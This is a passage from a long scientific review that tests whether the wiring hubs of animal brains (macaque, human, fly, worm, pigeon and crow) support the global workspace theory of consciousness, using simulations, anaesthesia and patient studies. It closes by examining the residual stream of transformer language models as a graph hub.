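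Each simulated region had a slow rhythm of about eight cycles a second. In the rich club, cycle length differed from the network average by 3.9 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 in the peripheral regions, which are not hubs and have no direct connections to the club. Regions also tended to peak in groups, and the prefrontal hub 12l stayed in the same group almost ten times as long as VOT, a peripheral visual area.

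Gollo and colleagues then repeated the simulation on randomised networks. When the randomisation preserved each region's degree, regions differed in regularity about as much as in the real network. They differed least in networks where every region had the same number of inputs. The hubs' stability therefore comes largely from their many inputs, and dense connections within the rich club are not needed to explain it.

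The result fits workspace theory poorly. A region with many inputs tends to follow the average of the whole network, which is why Gollo and colleagues describe the hubs as "slaves" of their own power. A workspace hub would instead have to let one content prevail over the rest. However, the hubs also kept their neighbours in step with each other, with values up to ten times as high as for other regions. Shanahan's account of coupling requires this kind of synchrony.

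Both findings concern spontaneous activity, with no stimulus to broadcast. They also depend on how many inputs the matrix lists for each area, and the matrix counts untested connections as absent. The hubs may therefore be stable partly because anatomists have looked for their inputs more thoroughly.

### Getting a signal to the frontal lobe

If areas formed a chain with only forward connections, a signal could reach the far end if each connection was strong enough. But the cortex also has many feedback connections, which form loops like those in the hub example, so connections strong enough to carry a signal a long way may also make it grow out of control.

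Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, when they simulated the macaque cortex using tracer data on the direction and strength of its connections. They solved it with balanced amplification, in which strong inhibition closely follows strong excitation.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in each step a group of excitatory cells excites itself and a group of inhibitory cells by 1.5 times its own activity. Without inhibition, a pulse of 1 would grow to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. If the inhibitory cells subtract 1.3 times their own activity from both groups, the pulse still grows to 1.5 in the first step, because the inhibitory cells are not yet active, but then it falls to 0.3 and 0.06. The pulse is briefly strong enough to pass on, and the network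 remains stable.

With balanced amplification, signals travelled reliably in models of both average firing rates and individual spiking neurons. Joglekar and colleagues also found a threshold for activity in the prefrontal cortex. They regard this as support for ignition, but ignition also requires the activity to last.

The balance between excitation and inhibition can change a simulation's result even when the wiring stays the same. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* describes two versions of this balance in earlier models. With a detailed balance, different areas worked at different speeds, but signals faded on the way. With the kind of amplification that Joglekar and colleagues used, signals travelled with much less loss, but the differences in speed disappeared. The study uses recordings from marmosets to look for a way to combine different speeds with reliable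 signals.

Modellers sometimes have to go beyond the anatomical data to obtain plausible activity. In *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, which simulates the macaque's visual areas, long-range connections form more synapses on excitatory than on inhibitory neurons. The network was stable only if the synapses on inhibitory neurons were stronger. Experiments in mouse visual cortex partly support this assumption. According to *Building on models*, the modellers also had to change the connections slightly to get reasonable firing rates.

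### A hit and a miss on the same wiring

The most detailed simulation of ignition on measured wiring is by Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. Their model connects 40 areas of the macaque cortex according to retrograde tracer data, with two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population in each area. To imitate an experiment in which a monkey has to report a faint stimulus, they injected a small current into the model's primary visual cortex (V1) for 50 milliseconds.

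Activity in V1 rose with the strength of the stimulus and soon returned to normal. In the prefrontal and parietal cortex, activity reached a high level after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there in some trials, while in others it rose briefly or not at all. The researchers classed the first kind of trial as hits and the second as misses. A weak stimulus produced a hit in about 20 per cent of trials and a strong one in about 80 per cent, but the final level of activity in a hit was the same for both.

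The same stimulus, connections and settings could produce either a hit or a miss depending only on random noise, so a map of connections could not distinguish the two.

To explain the two outcomes, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to a single area. On their scale, its excitation has stable levels near 0 and 0.5, and a tipping point at about 0.2. During the stimulus, the lower stable level disappears and excitation starts to climb, faster in some trials than in others because of the noise. If excitation has passed 0.2 when the stimulus ends, it continues to the upper level. Otherwise, it falls back to the lower one. This temporary change in the number of stable levels is the "bifurcation" in the paper's title.

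Ignition across the cortex also depended on two types of receptor, the molecules through which neurons respond to the transmitter glutamate. In the model, fast-acting AMPA receptors carry the signal forward to the prefrontal cortex, and slower NMDA receptors in the feedback pathways help to sustain it. Klatzmann and colleagues also found that how long ignition takes varies with the proportion of NMDA receptors. Tracer data contain no information about receptors, so the researchers had to search for receptor settings that worked.

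The researchers chose the model's settings to produce realistic activity, so the ignition itself is not a prediction from the wiring. But the settings implied that sensory areas have a higher ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors than association areas do. This was not obvious beforehand, because research on working memory had emphasised NMDA receptors in the prefrontal cortex. Measurements of receptor density across the macaque cortex agreed with the prediction.

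The model provides less evidence about the rest of the workspace. The researchers defined a hit by sustained activity in prefrontal area 9/46d, so the simulation can't test whether conscious access requires the prefrontal cortex. The detection task has only one stimulus, so it involves ignition without competition between contents. The model also leaves out the structures below the cortex, where Schulte and colleagues found most of the human hubs. The ignited areas may not excite everything they reach. Activity patterns from early in a trial partly reversed later, and Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that the net effect of the higher areas was to inhibit the lower visual ones.

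Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues also found a role for long-distance suppression in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* (2026). They fitted models based on human, macaque and mouse connectomes to recordings of brain activity. In all three species, the models reproduced the recordings faithfully only when they combined cooperation within modules with diffuse long-distance competition. In the preprint, *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species*, competition means that activity in one region suppresses activity in another.

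Workspace theory requires competition between distant regions. The anatomical maps of these brains do not show it, so Luppi and colleagues had to infer it from activity. But the competition they found is diffuse and may take place throughout the network, whereas Shanahan expects rival coalitions to compete for a small core.

### A simulated fly brain

The best evidence that researchers can infer activity from wiring comes from the fruit fly. An early attempt, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, simulated 20,089 neurons using connections predicted from images of their shapes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using the synapses of the whole-brain connectome.

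They gave every neuron the same simple rule. Each input moves the cell's voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back to its resting level, and the cell fires if it reaches a threshold 7 millivolts above that level. The strength of a connection is

number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory) × 0.275 mV

Shiu and colleagues took the synapse counts from the connectome and the signs from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter. They took all the other values from earlier work except the 0.275, which they chose so that a moderate sugar signal produced about 80 per cent of the maximum response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis. In their equations, the effect of each input builds up slowly and fades, so a single volley makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. Few connections in the fly are that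 strong, so a neuron usually needs several active partners or a rapid series of inputs to fire.

Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. The researchers then shuffled the connection strengths, which kept the same mixture of strong and weak connections. Stimulation now activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The team compared 164 predictions with experiments and found that 91 per cent were correct, but some were easy to get right. In one experiment, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the proboscis extended. The model correctly predicted 10 of the 14 types that caused extension and wrongly included one other, so 95 per cent of its predictions in this experiment were correct. Predicting that no type would cause extension would have been correct 87 per cent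 of the time. Without this experiment, the overall accuracy is 84 per cent.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food with a little salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both results.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Despite this similar wiring, the simulation predicted that only the first group would activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. Shiu and colleagues traced the difference to three apparently inhibitory neurons that the second group also excites. When they silenced these three in the simulation, the second group activated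 the grooming neuron too, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly. Direct connections were therefore a better guide to influence when the researchers also considered the surrounding circuit and which of its connections were excitatory or inhibitory.

Sapkal and colleagues also used the model. They stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons together with its neurons for locomotion, and correctly identified cells that regulate walking.

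The accuracy changed little when Shiu and colleagues made all the connections 30 per cent stronger or weaker. It depended more on which connections they treated as excitatory and which as inhibitory. They had assumed that glutamate is inhibitory, though in the fly it can also be excitatory. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding in the simulation, and the false positive rate in the light experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

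Several of their other assumptions would matter more for a test of the workspace than they do for feeding.

| Assumption | Consequence for a test of the workspace |
|---|---|
| Neurons are silent without a stimulus | Inhibition has no effect on a cell that is not already active |
| Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine simply excite | The model leaves out slow changes in how readily cells respond |
| There are no neuropeptides or gap junctions | Signals that use these routes do not spread |
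| Each neuron acts as a single unit | An input to one branch affects all of the cell's outputs |

The first assumption caused at least one error. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory cell, which can't happen if that cell is already silent. The same problem would affect the fly's largest hubs, most of which are inhibitory.

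With these limits, the simulated activity looks unlike a broadcast. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the total. Sugar and water activated 250 of the same neurons, but sugar and bitter shared only two. Bitter tastes suppressed feeding by inhibiting neurons just before the motor neurons, so sugar and bitter could compete without a hub shared by the whole brain.

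This is weak evidence that flies lack a workspace. In real flies, sugar also affects memory, egg-laying and the search for food, and some of these effects may depend on signals that the model omits. Shiu and colleagues claim only that they can simulate local circuits from the senses to movement, where a signal travels only a short way and does not need to sustain itself.

However, simulations based on the fly's wiring can produce sustained activity. Shiu and colleagues point out that a similar model reproduced the behaviour of a ring of neurons in the fly's navigation system, where the position of activity on the ring represents the direction the fly is facing. The ring can represent only one direction at a time, much as a workspace holds one content, but it is part of a single specialised system.

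## Recordings and interventions in living brains

People lose consciousness every night in sleep, and anaesthesia can have the same effect within minutes, but the pathways between their brain regions stay in place. Researchers can therefore hold the large-scale wiring fixed, as in a simulation, and see what else has to change for consciousness to be lost. They have also gone beyond correlations by stimulating or silencing single neurons in worms and by having crows report what they saw.

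### The same wiring, awake and sedated

Most of the anaesthesia studies used propofol, which strengthens inhibition by acting on receptors for the transmitter GABA. The drug changes how neurons respond to each other without removing any pathways.

Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues (2015), in *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity*, scanned three macaques with functional MRI while the animals were awake and at two depths of sedation. Correlations between distant regions, averaged over a whole 20-minute session, partly survived sedation, so they were a poor guide to whether a monkey was conscious. The researchers then divided each session into short overlapping windows, sorted the patterns of functional connectivity among 82 cortical regions into seven recurring types, and ranked the types by their similarity to an anatomical map based on the CoCoMac tracer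 database.

| | Awake | Moderate sedation | Deep sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the pattern most like the anatomy | 16% | 41% | 48% |
| How far similarity to the anatomy explains a pattern's frequency (R²) | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The map of anatomical connections was a better predictor of how often each of the seven patterns occurred in sedated monkeys than in awake ones. In awake monkeys, the pattern most like the anatomy occurred close to 14 per cent of the time, the share each would have if all seven were equally common, and similarity to the anatomy explained almost none of the differences in frequency. Under sedation, similarity to the anatomy explained most of those differences, and the two patterns least like the anatomy never occurred.

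Each R² value comes from only seven points. Similarity to the anatomy also may not be the feature that matters, because the patterns most like the anatomy had the weakest coupling between regions. In computer models, weakly coupled regions produce activity that follows the strongest connections. Propofol may therefore weaken communication between regions, and the similarity to the anatomy may be a by-product.

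Sedation also removed most of the negative correlations, in which one region's activity falls as another's rises. Barttfeld and colleagues, who include Dehaene, link these negative correlations to ignition, because the winning content is supposed to suppress competing content. But their scanner took one image every 2.4 seconds, so a single image could span a dozen or more of the brief broadcasts that Baars and colleagues describe. The recordings show that the awake brain moves through more varied states, but they don't show that any of those states is a broadcast.

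Other studies support this. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* describes a closer match between anatomy and activity as a recognised sign of unconsciousness, and tests for it in people under propofol. *Transient brain activity dynamics discriminate levels of consciousness during anesthesia* reports that the macaque's functional networks keep their spatial layout under several anaesthetics, but their timing changes considerably.

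These results show that a connective core is not enough for a conscious state. If a brain has the same connectome when conscious and when unconscious, no measure calculated from that connectome, such as a rich-club coefficient or a knotty centre, can distinguish the two states.

A brain might still need a core to be capable of conscious access, just as a radio needs an aerial to receive anything, even though the aerial is still there when the radio is off. Shanahan called the core a prerequisite, so a sedated monkey with an intact core doesn't contradict him. To test whether the core is necessary, researchers have to compare brains that differ in their wiring.

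### Waking an anaesthetised monkey

*Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* describes an attempt to reverse the effects of anaesthesia in macaques while the drug was still acting. The researchers implanted electrodes in the thalamus and looked for two signs of consciousness. One was the varied series of connectivity patterns. The other was the response to a sequence of tones that breaks an established rule. Such a sequence activates a widespread cortical network in awake monkeys, but under anaesthesia the response is disorganised or absent. Stimulating the central thalamus woke the animals and restored both signs. Stimulating a control site elsewhere in the thalamus did not wake them.

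This is stronger evidence than a comparison of awake and sedated animals, because the researchers caused the change. It also shows how much one small structure can influence activity across the cortex, as we might expect if the subcortical hubs in Schulte and colleagues' human map are real. However, the stimulation also restored wakefulness, so the central thalamus may keep the cortex responsive without carrying any of the content that a workspace would broadcast.

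A sign of unconsciousness should not be specific to one drug. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* compares awake macaques with animals under propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine, which act through different molecular mechanisms. It describes a reorganisation of brain activity that all three drugs produce, and examines whether stimulating the thalamus can reverse it.

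### Patients with brain injuries

Demertzi, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2019), in *Human consciousness is supported by dynamic complex patterns of brain signal coordination*, looked for similar patterns in people. Their 159 participants included healthy volunteers, patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some signs of awareness, and unresponsive patients, who are awake at times but show no such signs. They measured how closely activity was coordinated across 42 brain regions and found four recurring patterns. One combined positive and negative coordination over long distances and was most common in healthy people. Another had little coordination, closely resembled the brain's anatomical connections, and was most common in unresponsive patients.

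For each group, they fitted a line relating a pattern's frequency to its similarity to the anatomy. A slope of zero would mean no relationship. The median slope was 0.34 in healthy people, 0.94 in minimally conscious patients and 1.5 in unresponsive patients.

Unlike the macaque experiment, this comparison did not hold the wiring fixed. The patients had severe brain injuries, and the anatomical map came from other people. Missing pathways might have made a patient's activity resemble that map either more or less closely.

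Two smaller groups help to separate consciousness from injury. In one, 11 patients seemed unresponsive at the bedside, but some could follow instructions in the scanner to imagine particular activities. Those who could had slopes similar to healthy people's. In the other group, 23 patients were scanned under propofol. The differences between diagnoses disappeared, and the pattern with little coordination was the most common for every diagnosis.

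*A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics in the human brain and the state of consciousness* objects that the patterns may track responsiveness and the cognitive ability it requires. This problem remains even when comparing patients who all seemed unresponsive, because those who can imagine a game of tennis on request must have considerable cognitive abilities as well as consciousness. The objection matters more for anyone who takes the patterns as a sign of experience than for workspace theory as an account of access, since using information to follow an instruction is a form of access.

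*Disruption in structural–functional network repertoire and time-resolved subcortical fronto-temporoparietal connectivity* also found a smaller range of network states in unresponsive patients than in minimally conscious ones. Studies of such patients could test capacity, which studies of anaesthesia cannot. Researchers would need to map each patient's surviving pathways and see whether patients who have lost the links between hubs are less likely to regain consciousness than those with equally large injuries elsewhere.

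### Hubs that move under propofol

Lee, Mashour and colleagues (2013), in *Reconfiguration of Network Hub Structure after Propofol-Induced Unconsciousness*, proposed that anaesthetics would change the hubs of functional networks, since efficient transmission of information depends on hubs. In later studies the hubs did change under propofol, but their new locations differed from study to study.

In *Reorganisation of Brain Hubs across Altered States of Consciousness* (2020), Vatansever, Schröter and colleagues scanned 19 volunteers before sedation and under light and moderate sedation. The brain network's division into modules hardly changed, but connections weakened in visual, auditory and sensorimotor regions and within the rich club, and strengthened in subcortical regions. Volunteers whose rich-club connections weakened more between light and moderate sedation also tended to have a larger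 increase in errors when sorting words into living and non-living things (r = −0.71).

That correlation links the rich club to performance, but not clearly to the depth of sedation. On average, the rich club was no weaker under moderate sedation than under light sedation, and its change was unrelated to the change in propofol concentration. The volunteers also remained conscious, though less alert, so the study provides little evidence about loss of consciousness.

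The table shows how far the studies differ on the location of the hubs.

| Source | Hubs that weaken or disappear | Hubs that appear or strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Vatansever and colleagues, from light to moderate sedation | regions in the visual, auditory, sensorimotor and default mode networks | thalamus, pallidum, anterior insula |
| *Altered hub configurations during propofol-induced loss of consciousness* | angular gyrus, precuneus, posterior cingulate and frontal regions | occipital lobe and cerebellum, under deep sedation |
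| *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, a review | parietal regions | frontal regions |
| *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*, two patients with disorders of consciousness | not specified | posterior regions |

One study found that the occipital lobe, which processes vision, gains hubs, while another found that visual regions lose strength. If functional hubs were a reliable sign of broadcasting, a move towards frontal hubs during unconsciousness would also be awkward for theories that give the prefrontal cortex a key role in broadcasting.

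A region can look like a functional hub without sending signals to other regions. Suppose five regions all receive the same background signal. The signal's correlation with activity is 0.9 in the first region and 0.5 in each of the other four, and the rest of each region's activity is independent noise. The correlation between two regions is then the product of their correlations with the signal, so it is 0.45 between the first region and each of the others, and 0.25 between any two of the others. If researchers count correlations above 0.4 as connections, the first region has four connections and the others have one each. The first region therefore looks like a hub, although none of the five communicates with any other.

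### A functional rich club

To identify a workspace from brain activity, researchers need some evidence of which way information flows between regions. In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) estimated this direction from functional MRI scans of 1,003 people, recorded at rest and during seven tasks covering working memory, movement, gambling, language, social judgement, emotion and reasoning about relations.

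They measured the flow from a region X to a region Y by how much X's past activity helps to predict Y's next activity, once Y's own past has been taken into account:

flow from X to Y = I(next Y ; past X | past Y) / I(next Y ; past X and past Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y's past provides 0.8 bits of information about its next activity, and adding X's past raises this to 1 bit, the flow from X to Y is 0.2/1, or 0.2. The flow from Y to X can be different.

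For each condition, Deco and colleagues looked for a functional rich club, the smallest set of regions with dense flow among themselves, high incoming flow and low outgoing flow. They expected the club's membership to change with the task, so they defined the workspace as the regions that belong to it in all eight conditions. Eight of the 80 regions in their map qualified: the left precuneus, left posterior cingulate cortex, left and right isthmus of the cingulate, left putamen, left nucleus accumbens, right hippocampus and right amygdala.

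This set hardly resembles the anatomical rich club. The anatomical club in the same map has ten members, including the thalamus and superior frontal cortex on both sides, and the two sets share only the left precuneus and right isthmus of the cingulate. Two sets of eight and ten regions drawn at random from 80 would share one region on average, and at least two about a quarter of the time. The overlap is therefore no evidence that the anatomical hubs are also the functional ones.

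The set doesn't fit the frontoparietal prediction of Mashour and colleagues well either. It includes the precuneus, one of the hubs they mention, but no part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Relaxing the requirement to six of the eight conditions adds only one frontal region, the rostral anterior cingulate cortex on both sides. Deco and colleagues instead think the set matches the broader functions that Dehaene and Changeux assigned to the workspace, since the hippocampus supports memory, and the amygdala, putamen and nucleus accumbens help with evaluation.

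The definition of the functional rich club may explain why the frontal regions are missing. It selects regions that receive a lot and send little, so it excludes any region that broadcasts strongly. The highest outgoing flow was in sensory areas. The functional rich club is therefore at best the part of a workspace that receives information.

A set of regions common to all tasks and rest also need not be a workspace. Deco and colleagues compare the common set to the people who attend every executive meeting, but those people may not be the ones who make the decisions. Regions that keep a person awake or monitor the body would be active in every condition, whatever the person was thinking about. A region that joins the workspace only when its content is relevant would drop out of the common set. The club that changes with the task is therefore closer to the shifting workspace of Baars and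 colleagues than the eight common regions are.

To test whether the club matters, the researchers built a computer model of the resting brain and fitted it to the measured flows. The model's flows correlated at 0.6 with the measured ones. Removing the ten members of the resting club lowered this correlation by 0.28, while removing other regions lowered it by 0.16. Removing five members did more damage than removing five non-members, but removing four did not. These results show that the club is important for reproducing the measured flows in the model. They don't show what would happen to a person who lost these regions, or whether the lost flow carried a broadcast.

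Functional MRI also makes the direction of signals hard to establish, because blood flow responds faster in some regions than in others. A slow-responding region may appear to receive signals from a fast-responding one. Deco and colleagues compared their results with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity and is much faster. The two methods correlated at 0.40 for incoming flow and 0.41 for outgoing flow. This check covered only the cortex, so it provides no support for the four members of the common set that lie below it. The researchers did not study ignition, which is too fast for functional MRI.

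Onoda and Akama (2024), in *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, found a different core in data from the same project, with 957 people and the same eight conditions. They were testing integrated information theory, a rival of workspace theory. Under integrated information theory, consciousness is the information a system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. They looked for a set of regions that cannot be split in two without cutting strong connections in both directions. If one half influences the other with a strength of 5 and is influenced in return with a strength of 1, the link between them counts as 1. This rule excludes regions that mainly receive influence, which the functional rich club tends to include.

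Onoda and Akama's core contains 35 of 100 cortical regions, mainly in the prefrontal, parietal and visual cortex. They regard the set of regions that Deco and colleagues found as inconsistent with the frontoparietal prediction, whereas their own core partly agrees with it. But when they divided the cortex into only 17 networks, the core moved to the default mode network, which includes the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex. They preferred the map with 100 regions because its core was the most stable across tasks. This choice assumes that a stable core exists.

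They also cite work that could reconcile the two results by dividing the workspace into gateways, which collect information, and broadcasters, which distribute it. The gateways lie mainly in the default mode network and the broadcasters mainly in the frontoparietal network. On this view, Deco and colleagues found some of the gateways, while theories that focus on the prefrontal cortex describe the broadcasters.

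If the core is needed for consciousness, it should change in sleep. Onoda and Akama compared it with cores from 33 other people who were falling asleep in a scanner. After they adjusted the sleep recordings to match the timing of the task data, the layout correlated with the original core at 0.19 in sessions spent mostly awake, and not at all in light sleep. Without the adjustment, even the waking sessions did not match significantly. Because the match was so weak in awake people, the original core is a poor standard for judging what is lost in sleep.

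### Stimulating and silencing neurons in the worm

In *C. elegans*, researchers can test the link between wiring and activity one neuron at a time. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated single neurons with light in 113 worms and recorded which other neurons in the head responded. They tested 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of them (6 per cent) showed a reliable response.

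On average, activating one neuron reliably affected only about 10 of the 188 neurons in the head. A broadcast would reach many more, though a few neurons might affect far more than the average. Some of the clearest responses were inside the worm's rich club. For example, activating the command neuron AVE produced a response in AVA, as the strong wiring between them would suggest. Three of the club's 11 members, the two PVC neurons and DVA, have their cell bodies in the tail, where the experiment did not record.

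To test how well wiring predicts these responses, Randi and colleagues simulated them from the connectome, including indirect routes through other neurons. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger real ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than giving every pair the average response (R² was below 0). Many directly connected neurons had no measurable effect on each other, and some pairs responded strongly although the model predicted almost no response.

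The missing strengths and signs of the connections explain part of the gap. When the researchers chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their recordings, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor. Responses fitted the anatomy better in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and some other chemicals normally, which suggests that signals outside synapses also caused part of the gap. Some of these signals acted within a second, so such signals are not always too slow for a workspace.

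Randi and colleagues also found that their atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* similarly reports that the groups of neurons in the measured atlas differ from those that synchronise in a simulation based on the wiring, though the atlas and the simulation do not cover exactly the same neurons. The atlas might have looked different in another behavioural state, because the worms were immobilised and less active than normal, and the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next.

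In 2022, Kerem Uzel, Saul Kato and Manuel Zimmer found that some features of the worm's wiring do predict which neurons will be active together. They compared the connectome with recordings of spontaneous activity across the nervous system. A direct connection between two neurons predicted this less well than the wider pattern of connections, such as whether both neurons receive input from similar sets of partners. Adding the strength of the connections did not improve the predictions. Hub neurons were central to the predictive patterns, and when the researchers silenced several hubs, correlations across the brain broke down.

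Uzel and colleagues predicted which neurons are active together, which can happen because they share an input. Randi and colleagues predicted how strongly one neuron drives another, which is harder. Wiring may be a fair guide to which neurons belong to the same large pattern of activity but a poor guide to the effect of a signal that starts at a particular neuron, and that effect is what matters for a broadcast.

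Silencing the worm's hubs still provides the most direct evidence in any animal that neurons at the centre of a connectome help coordinate activity across the brain. The result fits the coupling role that Shanahan gives the connective core. But much of the worm's brain-wide activity corresponds to its current movement, such as crawling forwards, reversing or turning. Silencing the hubs would have the same effect if they kept the nervous system committed to one movement without making the content of a sensation available to many processes.

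### What a crow reports seeing

The best recordings from a bird's proposed core come from the NCL, one of the main hubs in the pigeon matrix. In 2020 Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint light. Some lights were so faint that the crows saw them on only some trials. After a delay, a coloured cue showed which response meant "yes" and which meant "no", so the crows couldn't prepare the right movement during the delay.

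Shortly after the light appeared, the activity of many NCL neurons mainly reflected its brightness. Later, it mainly reflected what the crow would report, even when the light was the same. This resembles the hits and misses in the model of Klatzmann and colleagues. The crow's brain has no layered cortex, so the experiment also weakens the case for including one in the definition of a workspace.

The NCL also shows signs of limited capacity. In 2021 Lukas Hahn and colleagues recorded from it while crows remembered several coloured items. As the number of items rose, the neurons carried less information about each one, much as in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The items seem to compete for a shared resource, as contents would in a workspace, but working memory can have limited capacity without being a workspace.

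These findings only partly support the pigeon core. They show that one of its hubs holds information that the bird can use to make a report, which the connection matrix could not show. They don't show that the information spreads from the NCL to the rest of the forebrain, because the researchers recorded at a single site. The same activity could arise elsewhere and reach the NCL afterwards. The matrix also comes from pigeons while the recordings come from crows, and the recordings don't show whether the hippocampal hubs belong to the same core.

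In 2017 Mehdi Behroozi and colleagues used brain imaging to examine functional connectivity in and around the hippocampal formation of awake pigeons at rest. The dorsomedial part of the hippocampus was the hub of this network and was closely linked to the CDL, one of the five hubs in the matrix. This supports placing the CDL in the hippocampal group, but it does not test the narrow link between that group and the NCL. That link matters more for whether the pigeon has one core or two.

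In 2020 Behroozi and colleagues scanned pigeons that were choosing whether to respond to a colour. They found different networks for responding, for withholding a response and for carrying out the movement. Networks that change with the task are compatible with a workspace that forms new coalitions, but also with separate specialised circuits for each stage. Researchers could distinguish the two by scanning pigeons while they try to detect faint lights and checking whether the NCL, the arcopallium and the hippocampal hubs all become active together when a pigeon reports a light but not when it misses one.

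### Widespread signals in the fly

Whole-brain recordings from flies show that signals can spread further than the simulated taste responses suggested. In 2021 Diego Pacheco, Mala Murthy and colleagues played sounds to fruit flies and found responses in most regions of the central brain, some of them in neurons that also respond to other senses. Responses in early auditory regions were nearly the same each time, but those in higher regions varied more between trials and between flies.

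Wide availability is one requirement of a broadcast. But the experiment didn't test two competing stimuli, so it can't show whether one signal spreads at the expense of another. Parallel pathways could also carry signals about the sound to all these regions without a common exchange. The variability in higher regions would be interesting if it predicted whether the fly acted on the sound, as ignition should.

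Movement has an even broader effect. Evan Schaffer and colleagues reported in 2023 that most of the neurons they imaged became more or less active when a fly ran. Small groups of neurons also had activity unrelated to the fly's behaviour. The researchers suggest that local circuits receive information about the wider situation in which they operate. This is close to what a workspace is supposed to provide, but a general change in arousal could have a similar effect while carrying very little specific content.

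The fly's wiring predicts some of this activity reasonably well, at least at the level of regions. Maxwell Turner, Kevin Mann and Thomas Clandinin found in 2021 that regions with stronger direct connections tend to have more strongly correlated activity at rest. The relationship was weaker in regions such as the mushroom body, where indirect connections mattered more. The contrast with the worm atlas may partly reflect scale, since averaging over thousands of neurons hides the differences between individual connections. A correlation at rest is also easier to predict than the path of a particular signal. To test for a broadcast in the fly, researchers could present competing sights and smells, record the whole brain, and see whether activity evoked by the stimulus that guides the fly's behaviour spreads widely while activity evoked by the other stays local.

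## Wiring graphs of artificial neural networks

Every connectome of an animal brain has gaps or errors, but the developers of an artificial neural network can list every connection and its exact strength, record all of the activity and change any part of it. If hubs are good evidence of a workspace, the evidence should be clearest in these networks. Yet engineers designed the most obvious hub in a modern language model, and it exists before the model has learned anything.

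### The residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. For each token's position in the text it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result:

new stream = old stream + output of the layer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a language model's residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

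A layer usually has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. A small transformer with four layers therefore has eight blocks. If we draw the stream as one node and each block as another, the graph is a star. The stream exchanges signals with all eight blocks and no two blocks connect directly, so the shortest paths between all 28 pairs of blocks pass through the stream. In the pigeon, the leading hub is on about 18 per cent of the shortest paths.

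This hub is present before training, when the connection strengths are random and the model produces gibberish, so it is not evidence of anything the network has learned. Training changes the strengths but adds no connections. The hub would also be unremarkable compared with a null model that keeps each node's degree, because a star is the only graph with these degrees.

### How the hub depends on the choice of nodes

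The star also contains paths that signals can't take, since the last block can't affect the first while the model processes a token. To show the order, we can draw the stream as nine nodes, one before the first block and one after each block. No node now stands out by degree, because every stream node except the two at the ends has four connections. Betweenness is highest in the middle of the stream, with 64 shortest paths through the central node and 28 through the one after the first block. Any chain has its highest betweenness in the middle, even in an untrained network, so this peak isn't evidence that the middle layers have a special role.

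If we instead leave out the stream and connect two blocks whenever one can read what the other wrote, each of the eight blocks has seven connections and there is no hub. The first block only sends and the last only receives. As in the densely connected macaque cortex, only connection strengths could distinguish the important nodes. For two attention heads, we can calculate the strength from the weights one uses to write to the stream and the other uses to read from it. Training changes these strengths, so this version of the graph can contain evidence of learning.

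If each node is a single unit, the network has many hubs. Suppose the stream has 1,000 numbers and each of 20 layers has an MLP with 4,000 units. Each MLP unit reads from and writes to all 1,000 numbers, so it has 2,000 connections. Each number in the stream has 160,000, not counting attention. But the MLPs do not link these 1,000 hubs directly to one another, so there is no rich club. Connection strengths help less here than they did for heads. In simple designs, an engineer can rotate the coordinates of the stream and adjust the weights without changing the model's outputs. This changes the strengths of nearly all the units' connections to the stream, so which hubs are strongest may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

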